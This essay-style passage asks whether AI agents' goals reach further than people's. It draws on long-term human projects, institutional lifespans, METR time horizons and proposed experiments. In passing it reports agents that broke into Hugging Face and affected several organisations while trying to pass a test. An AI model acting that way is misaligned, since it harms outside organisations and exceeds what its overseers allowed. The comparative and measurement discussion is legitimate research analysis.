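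In that case the council aims to protect the town in 2100, but most of its members do not. The aim also constrains the council's later decisions. If the members voted last year to finish the wall by 2050, and this year vote against every tax that could pay for it, they show the same inconsistency across two meetings. A group that notices the conflict and corrects it is keeping a goal. It can do this only if someone wrote down last year's decision and has the authority to bring it up.

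### Aims of centuries and of a million years

The longest-term official goals that are widely discussed concern nuclear waste. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited the radiation that people living near a planned waste site under Yucca Mountain, Nevada, could receive over the next 10,000 years. A federal court rejected that cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts had said the highest doses might come later. In 2008 the agency extended the standard to one million years, allowing 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that.

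The million-year figure is a stated aim, but it had some practical effect. Under the rule, the project could have lost its licence because of an engineer's new estimate of how fast the containers would corrode after 200,000 years. The test for goal scope checks for this kind of response. The engineers may have wanted only the licence. The written rule, together with the court and the scientists that had shaped it, linked their work to the distant outcome.

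Political support for the Yucca Mountain project lasted about 23 years, though its standard covered a million. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 as the only site to study. The law required the government to start taking waste from power stations by 1998, but it missed that date. In 2010 the government moved to withdraw its licence application, and Congress stopped the funding soon afterwards, before any spent fuel had arrived.

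Regulators had expected institutions to be fragile. For another underground store, in New Mexico, the agency's standard covers 10,000 years, but the designers could not count on guards, fences or maintenance for more than 100 years after the store closes. After that, they had to assume that only the rock and salt would prevent leaks, with nobody there to notice or fix one. The institution has a goal that reaches 10,000 years ahead, but it plans to act on that goal for only about 1% of that time.

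People sometimes take up the goal of finishing a large building that earlier generations abandoned. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, stopped around 1560 with the towers unfinished, resumed in 1842 and completed it in 1880. This took 632 years, but people were building for only about 350 of them. The two halves of a medieval drawing of the west front turned up in Darmstadt in 1814 and Paris in 1816, and the later builders followed it. The drawing preserved the goal, as a saved file can for an AI agent, without any mason having to plan as far ahead as 1880.

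An endowment adds money and a legal duty to a written plan. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He correctly calculated that at this rate each fund would grow to about £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city could then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which it would come to over £4 million.

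By 1990 Boston's fund held roughly $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, well short of Franklin's forecast. Suitable borrowers had become scarce in the nineteenth century, and the managers had invested much of the money in other ways. The stated aim and the legal commitment both reached two hundred years ahead. The money lasted that long, but the lending to craftsmen mostly did not. The arrangement depended on two city governments, both of which outlived Franklin.

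### How long institutions last

Most firms would have been poor trustees because they don't last long enough. About half of new American businesses close within five years, and about two thirds within ten. Larger companies do somewhat better at first. In 2015 Madeleine Daepp and colleagues reported that, among more than 25,000 companies publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009, about half of any group disappeared within roughly ten years, and older companies were no safer than younger ones. At that rate, one company in eight would last thirty years and about one in a thousand would last a century. But many of the companies in the study disappeared through mergers, and a buyer may continue a company's plans or cancel them.

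States last longer than firms, but their constitutions often don't. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in 2009 that national constitutions written since 1789 had a life expectancy of only 19 years. A country can keep its civil service, debts and dams through several constitutions, so the estimate measures how long a country stays committed to one set of rules, not how long the state lasts. A plan that depends on a constitutional guarantee may lose that guarantee within a single working life.

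Plans also fail while the institution survives. In work published in 2017, Martin Williams examined over 14,000 small development projects run by local governments in Ghana and estimated that about a third of those started were never finished. The unfinished projects took up nearly a fifth of the governments' investment. The officials and plans were still in place, but the agreement to keep funding one project broke down when others had supporters too. The rate of abandonment is probably higher for century-long aims, but nobody can calculate it from Ghana's figures.

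Such losses compound, as they do over an AI agent's hand-overs. If a new government takes office every four years and each has a 90% chance of keeping a long-term plan, the plan has about a 7% chance of lasting a century. If each has a 99% chance of keeping it, that rises to about 78%. Laws, contracts and independent agencies can make a plan more likely to be kept. A single figure for how far a government looks ahead would mislead, because the same ministry may have one plan protected by a treaty and another that lasts only until the next budget.

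Lists of great long-term projects leave out most of the failures. In 1339 Siena began extending its cathedral to make it one of the largest churches in Christendom. Plague reached the city in 1348, and the citizens gave up the plan some years later. Visitors can still see from the unfinished façade how large a church the city intended. Most abandoned plans left nothing so visible, so a historian who wants to know how far ahead medieval cities usually aimed would have to search the archives for them.

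## Whether a measurement can show that an AI's goals reach further than a human's

Human planning ranges from a few half-moves in a board game to a safety standard for the next million years, so whether an AI's goals reach further than a human's depends partly on which human figure is used for comparison. A bus driver who has never left her county may be paying into a pension that she will draw in 2060. A laboratory could therefore be wrong to conclude that its agent's goals reach further than hers because the agent can do a week's work, ran for eleven days and changed files on three continents, even if all those figures are accurate.

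### What a fair comparison needs

A measurement can show that an AI's goals reach further than a human's only if it measures the same quantity for both. If an agent's task is a week of work and a driver's pension is decades away, the week is an amount of work and the decades are a delay, so it means little that the decades are longer.

METR's task horizon does not compare people and models on the same measure either, because it is based on how long people take and how often models succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, also fits a success curve to METR's human testers and finds the task length at which it crosses the model's curve. The model is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post suggests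 that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty.

The crossing point can move this fast when the two curves have similar slopes. Suppose people's odds of success on a task of *t* hours are (1/*t*)^0.4, and a model's are (*H*/*t*)^0.6, where *H* is the model's 50% horizon in hours. The curves then cross at *H*³ hours, so doubling *H* from 2 to 4 moves the crossing from 8 hours to 64. Errors in the human data matter almost as much. If people's true 50% horizon were two hours instead of one, the crossing at 64 hours would move to 16.

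The human data are weak. If METR's testers were scored the way models are, they would have a 50% horizon of only about an hour, but many of them gave up on long tasks to earn bonuses on others. METR (2026) says it left failed attempts out of its time estimates because testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. It also says that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

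The laboratory also has to decide what counts as the agent. If it counts ten thousand instances as one agent because they pass a test for a group-level goal, the fair human comparison is a company or a ministry. If it counts a single instance as the agent, it cannot credit that instance with a project that dozens of others worked on. It has to choose the human comparison just as carefully, because an AI's goals could reach further than those of a household that plans mainly for next year, but less far than those of someone campaigning for stable food prices in 2080.

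A fair comparison also gives the person and the AI equal aids. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attributes humanity's power to transform the world to cognitive abilities that people use collectively, with the culture and technology they inherit. It would therefore be unfair to compare a person without a diary, a phone or colleagues to an agent with saved notes and a search tool. But people's tools now include AI agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of these tools cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices. Someone who can delegate to an agent can affect at least as much as the agent can, so no agent could exceed that person's reach. A more useful comparison would give the person every tool except the kind of AI being tested, and give the AI its scaffold but no human supervisor to correct it.

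Finally, the laboratory needs evidence of aims as well as effects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face affected several organisations while trying to pass a test. Arghal and colleagues note that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025) provides part of such a method by separating what a model can do from how fully it uses that ability. The researchers tested models on subtasks to measure their abilities, then gave them a larger task that required those abilities together. On some tasks, especially information gathering, the models did not fully use their abilities. Newer models may do better.

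### How one score can give two rankings

Suppose a person is restoring a river basin and an agent is rerouting a shipping company's cargo around a storm. The person's goals reach 1,000 km and 20 years, and the agent's reach 20,000 km and 48 hours. A single score has to combine distance and duration, and the result depends on how it combines them.

| Quantity | Person | Agent | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
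| Distance | 1,000 km | 20,000 km | Agent, 20 times |
| Duration | 175,320 hours | 48 hours | Person, about 3,650 times |
| Distance × duration | 175 million | 0.96 million | Person, about 183 times |
| Distance² × duration | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 0.19 × 10¹¹ | Person, about 9 times |
| Distance³ × duration | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 3.84 × 10¹⁴ | Agent, about 2.2 times |

Levin's diagram could justify either the first or the last of the three products, because it uses one axis for all three dimensions of space. The area of a shape in the diagram grows with distance times duration, but the region of space and time it represents grows with distance cubed times duration. The agent's product is larger than the human's only if distance is raised to a power above about 2.7, and the definition of goal scope doesn't specify the power.

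Cubing the distance also counts a ball 20,000 km in radius, most of it rock and empty space in which the agent has no goals. Multiplying by duration has a similar fault, because it treats a goal as filling all the space and time up to its furthest point. Doctor and colleagues allow an agent's concerns to occupy separate regions. A grandmother who cares about her village and a grandson in Australia has concerns that reach thousands of kilometres, but she cares about very little in between.

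### Requiring a lead on every axis

The alternative is to report the whole profile and call one profile larger than another only if it is at least as large on every axis and larger on at least one. By this rule, neither the river restorer nor the shipping agent has larger goals. That could change if both had the same aids. If the restorer used the agent's network connection to coordinate work with river projects on other continents, her profile might become 20,000 km and 20 years, which is larger than the agent's.

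This rule avoids arbitrary weights, but it often gives no verdict. Pezzulo and Levin list about seven dimensions of the light cone, if memory and anticipation count separately. If chance decided the leader on each, one profile would lead on all seven in one comparison out of 64. The dimensions are related, so a lead on one probably makes a lead on another more likely. Measurement error makes a verdict even rarer. Even if an AI were ahead on all seven, and each test had an 80% chance of detecting its lead, all seven tests would detect it only about 21% of the time.

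The analyst also has to choose the axes before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who disliked the conclusion could add an axis on which the other side leads. A claim about one named axis is easier to establish, as long as nobody presents it as a claim about goals in general.

### Reasons to expect larger goals in AI

Levin's scheme places no upper limit on the size of a light cone. He doubts that the human one is the largest possible, and expects artificial life, biomedical enhancement or engineered AI eventually to produce much larger selves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives an independent reason to expect this. The human brain is limited in cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and some or all of these limits need not apply to an artificial system.

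Both arguments suggest that larger goals are possible, but neither is evidence that any existing system has them. A chart can have no upper limit even if nothing larger than a human ever appears on it. More memory and speed could also make an agent better at pursuing small goals.

An AI's goals could not reach much further into the future than those of the most far-sighted people. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the fate of the Sun, billions of years from now, and who work towards long-distance space travel. A claim that AI looks further ahead would therefore have to be about how it compares with typical people, or how much effort goes into the distant aim.

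Pezzulo and Levin describe the flexibility and scalability of living things, which include setting new goals and expanding one's own abilities, as "largely unparalleled in current AI systems". Today's systems may be very flexible within a set task, but people usually supply the training data, the possible actions and the rewards. Pezzulo and Levin think this is changing rapidly as developers add self-play, curiosity and more autonomous scaffolds. Their comparison with living things is a judgement about kinds of ability, not a measurement of any system's cone. They also disclose that Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to work in bio-inspired AI, the approach their paper recommends.

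### Goals that cost nothing to state

The wording of a prompt is not evidence that an AI's goals reach further than a human's or a government's, because a user can type "keep every human language alive for a million years" into any chatbot.

People can state unlimited goals too. Doctor and colleagues discuss the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to help all sentient beings throughout time and space. In their scheme, taking the vow expands a person's sphere of concern from finite to infinite, although they accept that she probably won't notice any change. They draw her as a limited physical cone inside an unlimited sphere of care. If stated goals counted, no AI's goals could reach further than those of a person who had taken this vow.

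The same paper also proposes judging by effort, which would be stricter. It argues that a vow can be vast in its wording and still reflect a narrow range of concern. Someone who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for their own pleasure is an example, because everything they want comes from the limited needs of one mind.

Researchers could test whether a stated date affects what an agent does. Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to set up an archive. Storage that lasts 20 years costs 10 units, and storage that lasts 500 years costs 60. Whatever is left pays for a faster search tool, which users will rate next week. Researchers tell some copies of the agent that the archive must last until 2040, and others that it must last until 2400. If both groups buy the cheap storage, the date makes no difference. If only the second group buys the durable storage, the distant date is changing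 how the agent spends money that could have earned it a better rating.

A yes-or-no choice like this could miss a partial effect, which the method from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* could help detect. Researchers would first measure how thoroughly an agent can compare suppliers when that is its whole task, then how much of that ability it uses when the archive has to last 20 years or 400. An agent that could check 50 suppliers but checked only five for the 400-year archive would be putting little effort into its stated 400-year goal.

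### Goals borrowed from a user

An agent that buys the durable storage is still working towards a date somebody else chose. Doctor and colleagues use "stress" to mean the gap an agent works to close, and they describe human instructions as transferring stress from the person to the AI. They add that when people have to keep an artificial system going, it may make sense to consider the system together with its maintainer. On this view, the 400-year goal belongs to the user, and the agent helps her pursue it as a tool would.

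But excluding borrowed goals would also exclude many of the longest-term human goals. The engineers at Yucca Mountain did not invent the million-year standard, and the officials who managed Franklin's fund did not choose its 200-year term. By Levin's definition, a thermostat has a goal even though a person set the temperature. The size of a goal therefore doesn't depend on who thought of it. The comparison depends on which part of the system detects threats to the outcome and corrects for them.

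Researchers can test whether an agent's goals reach further than its user's by measuring each without the other. Suppose a woman and an agent look after a young wood together, and researchers find out how long each would keep adjusting the planting plan to new threats alone. If she would keep it up for two years, the agent for three months and the two together for ten years, the pair's goal persistence is greater than either member's. A report would be wrong to credit the agent with ten years or to treat it as a passive tool.

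A goal that an AI takes from a user can also reach further than the user's own goals. A user may idly ask for a plan that runs to 2300 and never think of it again, while an agent with standing instructions to review the plan does so every year. The objection that an AI's goals come from people is therefore a good reason to doubt that the AI came up with them, but not much reason to doubt that they reach far.

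Pezzulo and Levin call for methods to establish whether systems generate their own goals or inherit them. The two will be hard to separate cleanly, because any tendencies an agent shows without instructions come from its training, just as many of a person's come from evolution and upbringing.

### How present systems compare

AI systems exceed people most clearly in stated patience. This is weak evidence about their goals, since one of the models that looked patient on a questionnaire then largely ignored a deadline.

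An agent can easily act on more systems than an unaided person. But a person with ordinary scanning software can also reach thousands of machines, so the agent's lead may disappear when both have equivalent tools.

Agents are also much faster than people at some large projects, such as the translation of Bun. But speed is different from goal scope, and it can make a goal look smaller. Agents that finish a project in eleven days only have to keep the goal for that long, even if a human team would have to work towards it for a year.

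Planning depth can't yet be compared. The figures for the chess network and for people come from different games and different methods.

People can complete longer projects than AI agents can. Despite the week-long tasks that Faisal describes, OpenAI's agents still fail at most real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also do better on work that depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America.

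With help from courts and employers, people pursue goals such as paying off a mortgage or saving for a pension for decades, while the Bun project lasted eleven days with a supervisor. This gap exists partly because agents built on modern language models are only a few years old. Researchers will have to estimate how long agents could keep pursuing a goal from tests such as interrupting them or removing their memory.

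The most important axis is the furthest outcome that changes what an agent does, and here too the evidence suggests that human goals reach further. The Yucca Mountain standard linked engineers' work to conditions a million years away, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack were working only towards a passing mark. But those agents were taking a short test and had little reason to look further ahead, so their behaviour is little evidence of how they would act if a distant outcome were at stake.

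Researchers could compare people and agents directly by giving both the same version of the archive task, with the same tools, money and deadlines. They would lengthen the deadline step by step and record the longest one at which each participant still accepted a lower rating next week in exchange for durability. They would need a large and varied group of people, because people differ widely in how far ahead they look. Two hundred copies of one model would not be an equivalent group, since they share the same weights and would mostly show how consistent that model is. The result would therefore show only where one model, in one scaffold, falls within the human range. For example, the model might still choose durability at delays where 90% of people had stopped doing so.
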